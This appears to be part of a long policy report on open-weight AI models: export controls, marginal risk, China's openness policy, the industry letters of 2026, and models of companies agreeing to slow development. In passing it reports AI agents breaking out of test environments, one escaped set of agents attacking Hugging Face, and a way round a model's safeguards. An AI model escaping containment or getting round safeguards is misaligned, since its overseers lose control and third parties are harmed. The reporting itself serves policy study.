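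The Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2025), a think tank, is more worried about who gets the technology. Two days after the White House published the Action Plan, it warned that sharing increasingly powerful models with Chinese laboratories and military organisations could undermine American export controls. It compared the future risks to nuclear proliferation, although it thought existing models might not yet need strict containment. It wanted tighter chip controls and an urgent discussion of the limits of openness, but did not call for a halt.

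The Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS AF) also supports American leadership. Before the plan came out, it recommended chips that can report their location, strict export controls and measures to deter rivals from dangerous AI projects. Its published summary is about keeping chips away from "rogue actors" and doesn't mention open weights. IAPS researchers similarly urged the administration not to strengthen the Chinese AI industry, but two of them suggested the United States and China might need to agree on ways to keep AI systems easy to control.

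The position of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, is less clear. Scher and colleagues quote his 2023 estimate of a 20 percent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". That figure covers the dangers of AI in general, so it doesn't show how much he fears a larger number of holders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which he led, discusses the benefits of open weights as well as the risks.

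These groups could disagree about the same export. Someone who mainly wants to keep chips from China might accept their sale to a well-guarded data centre in the Gulf, but MIRI would still count that data centre as another site to monitor. Özcan and colleagues take a middle position on open weights and would allow more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe.

### The danger of having few holders

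Keeping AI in few hands could be more dangerous than spreading it. Whoever controls the only very powerful AI might gain enough economic and military power to rule permanently, leaving everyone else dependent on that person's goodwill. Scher and colleagues share this fear and expect that, without a halt, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology, probably at a private company with little public oversight. Governments could abuse such power too. Marsh warns that in a race with China, leaders could cite security as a reason to keep the best models for themselves and avoid scrutiny.

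The effect of adding holders depends on whether they can stop one another. Suppose each has an independent 20 percent chance of trying to seize power. If one well-behaved holder is enough to stop the rest, an attempt succeeds only if all of them try. The chance of that is 20 percent with a single holder but 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent, with five. But if one bad holder can cause a disaster whatever the others do, the chance of disaster rises from 20 percent with one holder to 67 percent with five.

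The defenders' hope that many systems will check one another is therefore reasonable for dangers that a group can resist, such as a company trying to dominate a market or a government trying to dominate its neighbours. It is much less reasonable for an engineered pandemic, which one careless or malicious holder could start.

Bostrom gives another reason to favour openness. If developers share their methods, influence over the future depends more on computing power, which is spread fairly widely and which governments can partly control. If they keep their methods secret, a small company that makes one crucial discovery could gain far more influence than its size would suggest. But sharing could also help a small group win if it needed only one more idea to complete what everyone else had published.

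The objection about power is most serious for those who want American leadership, since they would leave the strongest AI with a few American companies and the US government. A halt would avoid this by stopping anyone from building such a system. But it would require governments to track chips, monitor training and watch researchers, and Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could misuse those powers. They think safeguards could limit the abuse and that the risk is smaller than the risk of not halting.

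Bostrom has other reasons, besides shared flaws, to doubt that AI systems can be relied on to hold one another back. He points out that competition among humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet with them. Even if AI systems balanced one another at first, one might make a breakthrough, or several might join forces. He thinks the balance might last only if a state were strong enough to make the systems obey the law. Without such a state, people might be like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to ally with a stronger power and hope that it won.

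He also separates the number of independent decision-makers from the number of people with a say. A "singleton", his word for a world that can make decisions together at the highest level, could still take account of what many people want. Someone could therefore favour fewer independent holders of powerful AI without wanting a small group to rule. But no such arrangement exists yet, so for now fewer holders means trusting particular companies and governments.

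## If one country held back, would others fill the gap?

Keeping models and chips at home limits how many people have them only if no other country supplies similar ones. Chinese developers already publish models that come close to the best closed ones on some tests, so an American company would achieve little by withholding a similar model, though it could achieve much more by withholding one well ahead of anything people can download. Much also depends on whether China keeps allowing these releases, since in October 2026 it proposed requiring export licences for the weights of its most advanced models.

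### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what would have happened anyway. Suppose a company publishes a model that can help with hacking. If hackers can already download an equally good one, the marginal risk is close to zero, however much damage hacking does. If they would otherwise have waited six months for one, the release gives them six months of extra access. The same test applies to benefits and to chip sales, though substitutes for chips have so far been scarcer and worse.

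Whether one model can replace another depends on who needs it and for what. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, while the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models runs on one, as Daniel Commey points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* A hospital or a lone hacker with a single chip can't replace gpt-oss by downloading K3. They could pay a company that hosts K3, but that company might monitor how they use it. A model can also be a good substitute for one task and a poor one for another. For example, it might find flaws in software but be unable to carry out a whole attack.

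### Whose access does withholding delay?

In Commey's model, two groups look for a substitute if a laboratory restricts access to its AI system. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, might steal the system's weights, distill it or use a foreign system. Defenders, such as small companies and the volunteers who maintain free software, have fewer options.

Each group finds substitutes at a constant rate. The baseline is 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The share of a group that has a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−rate × *t*). After one year, 61 percent of adversaries and 50 percent of defenders have one. An immediate release would have given everyone access, so it raises access at that point by 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

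| Time since the laboratory restricted access | Adversaries with a substitute | Defenders with a substitute | Access a release would have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 16% | 79 points for adversaries, 84 for defenders |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% | 39 points for adversaries, 50 for defenders |
| 2 years | 85% | 75% | 15 points for adversaries, 25 for defenders |

At these rates, withholding the model reduces defenders' access more than adversaries' access. But Commey chose the rates as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. If defenders were the faster group, with a rate of 1.5 against 0.2 for adversaries, a release would add 82 points to adversaries' access after a year and only 22 to defenders'.

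Even if the baseline rates were right, they wouldn't be enough to decide whether to publish. The release adds about 1.3 times as much access for defenders as for adversaries, so it does more harm than good if a given amount of access lets adversaries do more than 1.3 times as much harm as it lets defenders prevent. In biology, the ratio of harm done to harm prevented could be far higher than 1.3, because a virus can spread faster than anyone can make a vaccine.

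Other people would misuse a model if it were easy to get but wouldn't bother to find a substitute. For them, a release adds nearly 100 points. Safeguards still help with this casual misuse, although experts can remove them. Commey assumes they deter 62 percent of it. The last drawback of a release is that nobody can recall published weights.

When Commey includes all of this, the best policy in the baseline case is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it with safeguards 1.72 years later. At the assumed speeds, a selected defender has about a 72 percent chance of having its protection working before a sophisticated adversary finds a substitute. Commey warns against treating the 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the longest delay Commey's model allows.

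The ranking is also sensitive to the assumptions. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of them:

- Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44 percent.
- Giving defenders the model first was best in 31 percent.
- Keeping access controlled was best in 18 percent, rising to 38 percent among the combinations with the most casual misuse.
- Release with minimal restrictions was best in 7 percent.

These shares aren't probabilities. With a wider range of assumptions, controlled access was best in 32 percent of cases.

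The model also assumes that adversaries and defenders find their substitutes independently. But if the substitute is a Chinese open-weight model, both groups can download it on the same day. As that happens more often, an American company's restraint puts defenders at less of a disadvantage.

### What a release adds for a rival developer

Commey's model starts after a laboratory has built its AI system, so it leaves out any effect a release has on racing between developers. A release could help defenders more than adversaries and still push other developers to hurry with their next system.

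The effect of holding back on a rival developer depends on how long it would have to wait for a comparable model. Suppose other developers each publish one at a random time, on average once a year. A newcomer that needs a base model will wait 2.4 months on average if there are five such developers, but a year if there is only one. American restraint therefore delays newcomers very little when there are many other suppliers. It delays established rivals even less, because they can train their own base models.

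That calculation treats the suppliers as independent, but if five companies answer to the same government, one new rule could stop all of them from publishing. The number of countries whose developers publish strong models may therefore matter more than the number of developers.

### Who else publishes strong models?

In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored higher on a general index than the latest models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek, and beat OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra. But its abilities are uneven. The next table shows some of the scores in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (roughly, "Moonshot opens the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro, which tops the open-source ranking on Agent Arena").

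| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 65.7 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific tasks) | 38.1 | 68.1 | 63.3 |
| ExploitGym (hacking) | 20.7 | 42.4 | 34.5 |

K3.1 Pro may be able to replace Astra for programming help, but it would be much less useful for hacking, partly because Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from its training. Moonshot says this cut the model's score on an internal hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* (in Spanish).

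Europe has one well-known developer of open-weight language models, Mistral in France. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told CNN that companies can use open models to build cybersecurity defences suited to their own needs. In December 2025, Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* rated the best Chinese models above both Mistral's and the American ones. A PYMNTS headline describes both Kimi and Mistral as matching the frontier, so Mistral may have caught up since.

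If China stopped publishing open-weight models, the United States could fill much of the gap. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model was less than three months behind K3.1 Pro in early December, which is a modest loss for someone who only needs a capable model to build on.

Countries without frontier laboratories would notice a halt sooner. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, is built on DeepSeek-V3, although the Japanese government helped pay for it. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

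### China's policy on openness

China's leaders have repeatedly endorsed open-source AI. In July 2025 the government published a plan for global AI governance that called for cross-border open-source communities, and Premier Li Qiang promised to "actively promote" open-source development. A year later President Xi Jinping repeated the commitment at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. At the same time, 29 countries founded a Shanghai-based organisation to cooperate on AI.

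In *The Week in AI Governance*, thezvi interprets the 2025 plan as a country that is behind asking the leader to share. That fits the economic models in which only followers publish, so China's enthusiasm for sharing might fade as its developers catch up.

There were signs of this within days of Xi's speech. Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Then on 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model met any of three conditions:

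- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP. No released Chinese model had reached this by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a recognised measure, which could be as narrow as training efficiency or the number of requests it handles.

China's proposed export controls would not restrict hosted access, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Chinese companies could therefore keep selling access to their best models abroad even if they could no longer publish the weights.

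The draft may be less strict than it looks. It exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry has proposed to grant licences for open-source releases automatically, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (roughly, "Revising the technology export catalogue, part one"; 2026). In early December the new controls were still a proposal, although exporters already had to register transfers of the listed technologies. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so.

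### Are Chinese developers closing their best models?

In November Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights, and promised smaller versions later. Alibaba may have been responding to the draft, but it had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* attributes an earlier closed Qwen release to company strategy, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still publishing their best models.

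Others have continued to publish but have made their models worse at hacking. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. Part of the October draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, so the companies may have been preparing for the ban. They also had other reasons to be careful. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

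Moonshot published K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft rules appeared, even though the model's 2.8 trillion parameters put it well over the proposed limit. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology gives developers an incentive to release large models before the rules become final. The releases of late 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what Chinese developers will publish once the rules are in force.

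### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models, 25 companies and other organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mistral. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and by 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

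The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training it themselves, keep prices down and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want the law to target only its unlawful uses.

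Most of their case is about the benefits of openness. They come closest to saying that others would fill the gap when they warn that early restrictions could "drive innovation overseas".

Many of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes some of their interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and it may need new customers as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, gets cheaper models and more control over them. The Decoder adds that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and that many signatories want to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic.

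OpenAI's public support for open weights is harder to interpret, because cheap open models threaten its sales. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. But The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models.

### The case for mandatory review

Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, Dario Amodei replied that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models. He called harmless ones a public good and said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists or foreign armies from using them.

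Amodei wants governments to require safety tests before release for both open and closed models. The tests would look for cyber and biological dangers and for signs that a model might act against its makers' intentions. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He disputes the letter's claim about defenders with the example of biology, where an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly but a defence would take years. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

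The voluntary American framework that followed in August exempted open-weight models, an exemption NDTV Profit calls a setback for Amodei. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's idea of an independent regulator resembles a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Google and other companies would have a say in how such a regulator worked.

Anthropic has commercial interests here. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) says Anthropic is alone in defending the closed-model business that OpenAI and Google also depend on. Compulsory tests would cost large companies a smaller share of their income than small ones. Amodei's other proposals, to keep powerful chips from China and stop large-scale distillation, would hold back the companies that undercut Anthropic's prices. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warns that restricting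 access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

Companies that restrict access to their models and companies that publish them both gain from the policies they support, whether or not those policies make anyone safer. As Commey explains, a company that restricts access keeps its subscription income even if the restriction protects nobody, while a company that publishes can undercut a competitor and leave other people to deal with the harm from misuse. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but we can't tell from them which side is right.

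### Will others do it anyway?

The claim that others will fill the gap is most convincing for models close to the current open frontier. If an American company published a model about as good as K3.1 Pro, people who can already run K3.1 Pro would gain very little. If it published its best closed model, they would gain something they couldn't get elsewhere. Closed models had reached K3.1 Pro's level about three months before early December, so the gain in general ability would be roughly three months of progress. The gain in hacking would probably be larger, since Astra's score on ExploitGym is twice K3.1 Pro's. A developer that needs six months for safety work would find it hard to give up a three-month lead.

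The supply of models from other countries may also depend on what the United States withholds. Amodei thinks distillation brings Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, and Bloomberg has reported that Moonshot can use about 20,000 Nvidia chips through an agreement with Alibaba. If Chinese developers rely heavily on both distillation and Nvidia chips, limiting their access to them would slow Chinese models much more than withholding American weights would.

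Other countries might copy restraint. The Chinese ministry said it had referred to international practice in writing its draft, and its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP matches the one in President Biden's 2023 order on AI and in a California law. Tencent and Moonshot weakened their models' hacking abilities after American companies had restricted access to their own most capable hacking models. China has its own infrastructure to protect, so its government and companies might have done this anyway. But these cases count against the assumption that another country will supply whatever one country holds back.

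Small marginal risks can also add up, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If a rule allows each release to increase the existing risk by 5 percent, ten successive releases that follow the rule can increase it by 63 percent.

A similar problem arises when several developers all argue that others will publish anyway. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models. Each expects the other four to publish, concludes that its own release would add nothing, and publishes. Each is right about the effect of its own release, but if all five had held back, nobody outside them would have such a model. The argument works for a company with good evidence that others will publish whatever it does. It is much weaker when the others are waiting to see what that company does, or would accept a rule that bound them all. A company that would publish even if its competitors agreed not to must have some other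 reason.

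## Which policies could reduce the pressure to race?

Gan's comparison suggests that a rule binding every developer can reduce the pressure to race far more than one company's restraint. Other policies limit who can compete, or the harm done when a developer gets something wrong. All of these policies have drawbacks, often for small companies and outside researchers.

### Testing before the weights are public

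Testing before release limits the harm a dangerous model can do, because the developer can still withhold the weights. Requiring every developer to test also makes speed less valuable, because nobody can get ahead by skipping the tests. Voluntary testing doesn't reduce the value of speed in this way, because the company in the greatest hurry can decline to test.

Developers test their models with automated tests, experts who try to draw out harmful behaviour, and trials comparing what people can do with and without a model's help. Zhang thinks these methods have taught developers a lot about their models. The methods can't prove a model safe, though, and Anthropic warned in February 2026 that it might soon be difficult or impossible to show that a new model falls below the next danger threshold.

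It is therefore unclear what a developer should do after a worrying but uncertain result. Zhang says government bodies regard withholding the weights as one of the strongest safeguards, yet there is no clear procedure for deciding when to do it. OpenAI published gpt-oss even though it might add biological capabilities. That may have been reasonable if it added little, but no common standard defined how much was too much. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

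Özcan and colleagues propose tying openness to demonstrated safety, but this is hard to do when tests provide so little assurance. Regulators would have to either reject almost all advanced models or approve them on weak evidence.

The American testing scheme avoids this problem by excluding open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes banning open models but argues that they should face the same safety requirements as closed ones, because ordinary use of either carries foreseeable risks.

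Compulsory national tests would favour large companies and would not bind developers in other countries. Tests can also go wrong. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

### A head start for defenders

A developer can give a model to selected defenders some months before publishing the weights, which was the best policy in Commey's baseline case. This gives the defenders time to fix the flaws the model finds. The delay also keeps the weights from competitors for longer, so the leaders have more time for safety work.

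Some developers already help defenders prepare for new models. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for defensive work and kept it out of general release. According to Ding and Anderson, Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. So a developer can help defenders and still publish its weights, even in a competitive market. But there are no figures for how many weaknesses the organisations fixed in time.

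A short delay may not be enough. If organisations fixed 5 percent of the remaining flaws each week, more than half would still be there after 12 weeks. A delay of a few months would achieve much less in biology, where defences take longer.

Someone also has to choose which defenders get access first. Large companies are the obvious candidates, while the volunteers who maintain free software may have to wait with everyone else. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* argues for preserving a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely.

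### Safeguards that survive modification

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, which is why refusals are easy to remove. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more durable, because an attacker then has to find that material and teach it to the model, which takes more skill and computing power.

When Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model kept most of its hacking ability on the company's own test. That result doesn't show how easily retraining would restore what the model lost. To find out, testers have to attack a copy of the model before release. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often fail to detect when further training has weakened a safeguard.

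Removing knowledge about attacks could make a model less useful to defenders, but developers may be able to separate attack and defence skills to some extent. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba were worse at attack and better at defence. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that technical safeguards could make open weights safer if governments also set standards and prepared society for the risks.

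Even a perfect safeguard against misuse would do little about racing, because a competitor could still build on everything else the model had learned.

### Sharing safety research without the weights

A developer can publish its methods for testing and controlling models while keeping the models closed. This helps competitors be careful without giving them the abilities of the developer's best model. The case for it is mainly theoretical. In Gan's model, faster safety research lowers the risk, although competing laboratories offset part of the gain by speeding up.

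Developers can't always share safety research without also sharing commercially useful methods. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways and also easier to sell. Outside researchers who see only what a developer chooses to publish also can't examine the weights themselves. Giving vetted researchers access on the developer's own computers would solve part of this problem, but the developer would decide whom to admit.

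### Selling access instead of chips

Selling access to a hosted model instead of chips limits who can compete. It also lets the American government cut customers off, as it did in June 2026.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* says a reported way round the model's safeguards apparently prompted the order. Two weeks later a second letter exempted some trusted partners, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions.

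Nobody could have withdrawn a published model this way, but the episode also gave foreign customers a reason not to depend on American services. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France warned at the G7 summit that month that an American habit of cutting off access would hurt American AI companies too. In mid-June, Z.AI published GLM-5.2, which American officials cannot shut off.

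The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that blocking legitimate foreign customers only sends them to competitors. So hosted access may keep customers from becoming rivals only as long as the government rarely interrupts it. Hosted access also doesn't stop distillation.

### What export law can reach

American export law has treated published weights more leniently than closed ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, added a control on the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It exempted weights that met the legal definition of "published". WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that whether an open-weight model counted as published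 would depend on its licence.

A developer could therefore have avoided the export control by publishing its model's weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so it would have covered fewer closed models each time a stronger open model was released.

The June letter to Anthropic went further by treating the use of a hosted model as requiring an export licence. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its legal authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that if the government has this power, it could regulate many cloud services that export controls have not covered before.

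Banning American developers from publishing weights would also raise a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Vagle says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free speech protections regardless.

Export controls also face practical objections. An article in Just Security points out that they would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access but do little about misuse inside the United States. Another Just Security article predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China and would lead more of the world to build on Chinese models. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* adds that broad controls could fracture international research and make it harder to see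 where models are going.

Khawam concludes that export controls can still work after the weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. The weights are no longer a chokepoint, but a government can still regulate the companies that sell chips, rent them out or host large models. It can also regulate the developer's next model, as long as the developer hasn't published it.

These controls limit what people can do with a published model, but not who has it. They would work best against a company that wants to train a more capable successor, and least well against someone running a small model on a single chip.

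### Conditions on foreign data centres

Commerce's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips applies at one of these chokepoints. It counts the computing power of linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work between them, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. Data centres must also find out who owns or controls their customers. Those already serving restricted companies above the limit had 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

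The rule's limit of about 750 chips appears to apply separately to unconnected data centres, so a Chinese company might rent 700 chips from each of ten operators without any of them reaching it. The company could not easily combine the chips for one large training run, but it could use them for experiments or to serve customers.

The conditions also favour American companies. In the five newly restricted countries, they only have to meet reporting requirements to be exempt, as The Vanguard USA explains, while a local competitor has to apply for a licence and wait.

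Enforcement is the larger weakness. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several agencies wanted to put Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips, on a list of suspected smugglers. Senator Maria Cantwell demanded to know why Commerce had not acted on a classified warning about the company in May, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026). The new rule lets Commerce respond to countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports, but this power will achieve little if officials don't act on what they already know.

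Other conditions protect models from theft. Marsh thinks data centres that could resist a hostile state would massively reduce the risk of weights being stolen. But he is as unsure about them as he is about export controls, because both could make a deal with China less likely.

### Checks on where chips are and what they do

A trusted server could check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy. The chip also needs a secret key that nobody can copy, or another computer could reply in its place.

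Location checks would help catch smuggling, but a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it. Location checks therefore need to be combined with checks on customers.

Marsh proposes a registry that records the location and owner of every AI chip above a certain power. He thinks the United States could begin on its own, because large data centres are hot and hard to hide. It could later compare its records with those of a Chinese registry. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would provide some of the same information.

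Marsh also wants equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. If it worked, it would close a gap in the November rule, which still allows enough computing power to adapt an open-weight model. Owners could keep earning money from their chips, so they would have less reason to resist than if inspectors shut the chips down. But engineers still have to develop the equipment, and Marsh estimates that installing and auditing it would take a few thousand trained people. Foreign buyers might also prefer chips that the US government can't monitor.

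### When two companies can slow down together

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

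In their model, each company chooses at every moment how fast to develop its AI, from a complete pause to top speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than top speed. A disaster becomes possible only once the more capable company's AI exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, and it would end both companies' profits for good. Each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

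Suppose progress at top speed raises a company's own profits at a rate of 0.4 a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.2, and safety knowledge advances at half of top speed. If both companies race, their profits grow at a rate of 0.2 a year. If both keep to the pace of safety knowledge, their profits grow at 0.1. Racing therefore adds 0.1 a year to growth, so both do better by racing if the risk of disaster is below a rate of 0.1 a year, which is equivalent to a 9.5 percent chance each year.

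The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to this example. It assumes the risk is the same no matter how far ahead of safety the companies are.

| Speed of safety progress, as a share of top speed | Yearly risk at which only racing can last | Yearly risk at which either can last | Yearly risk at which only the slower pace can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 9.5% | 9.5% to 18% | Above 18% |
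| 80% | Below 3.9% | 3.9% to 7.7% | Above 7.7% |

Faster safety research makes a slower pace easier to sustain, because companies give up less growth by waiting for safety to catch up. This is a reason to share safety research. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that companies can still get stuck in a race when safety advances almost as fast as development.

In the middle range, both companies would prefer the slower pace, but neither can achieve it alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, and ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced. The slower pace lasts only if each company expects the other to join in. The leader then waits for the follower to catch up, and both advance only as fast as safety does. The companies can also sustain the slower pace by each threatening to race forever if the other speeds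 up.

This means the leader has to give up its lead. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a long lead makes the leader careful. With only two companies, a weight release that let the follower catch up might make it easier to agree on a slower pace. But a release also helps companies and states outside the agreement, and the model leaves these out. If a third developer were four months behind and kept going at top speed while the two leaders slowed to half speed, it would catch up in eight months.

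The companies in the model count only their own losses, so they would slow down more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. But real companies might disagree about how large the risk is and what safety research can handle. Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who warn that government intervention could protect the leading companies and their profits.

### Why hidden models make it harder

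Companies use new models internally before they release them. Suppose a company can hide a model for six months, and developing safely again means moving at half of top speed. If the company secretly races for those six months, it gains a lead over a rival that develops safely, worth three months of work at top speed. The rival can then start racing too but can't undo the lead. The longer a company can hide its progress, the more tempting it is to race in secret.

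If the risk of disaster is low, the companies race even if they can't hide anything, and if it is high enough, they can keep to the slower pace despite the secrecy. For risks between those levels, Fudenberg and Koh derive the longest delay at which the companies can keep to the slower pace. In the example above, if money a year away is worth about a quarter less than money now, the longest delay is about six months when the yearly risk of disaster is 10.4 percent and about three years when it is 13.9 percent.

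In the model, a hidden system is harmless until its developer deploys it. The OpenAI agents that escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face give reason to doubt that assumption, so these figures may understate the danger of secrecy.

Giving defenders a head start can create the same difficulty, because it lengthens the time between building a model and releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest a remedy that doesn't require earlier release. An independent organisation that tests AI systems, such as METR, could work inside each company and report what its unreleased models can do. Rivals would then learn that a company had sped up when it happened, rather than months later.

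Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's ability can increase risk, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's result. But the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose a safety level once and cannot react afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep watching each other, so each knows that the other will respond if it speeds up.

Publishing weights is a poor way to show rivals a developer's progress. It reveals what one finished model can do but not what the developer is building next, and it also gives rivals the model. An evaluator's report on an unreleased model could give rivals the information they need to keep to a slower pace without helping them catch up.

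Evaluators could still miss a hidden project or leak technical secrets, and an arrangement between American companies would not cover Chinese ones. Marsh suggests that the American and Chinese governments begin by telling each other about AI progress and checking each other's large data centres.
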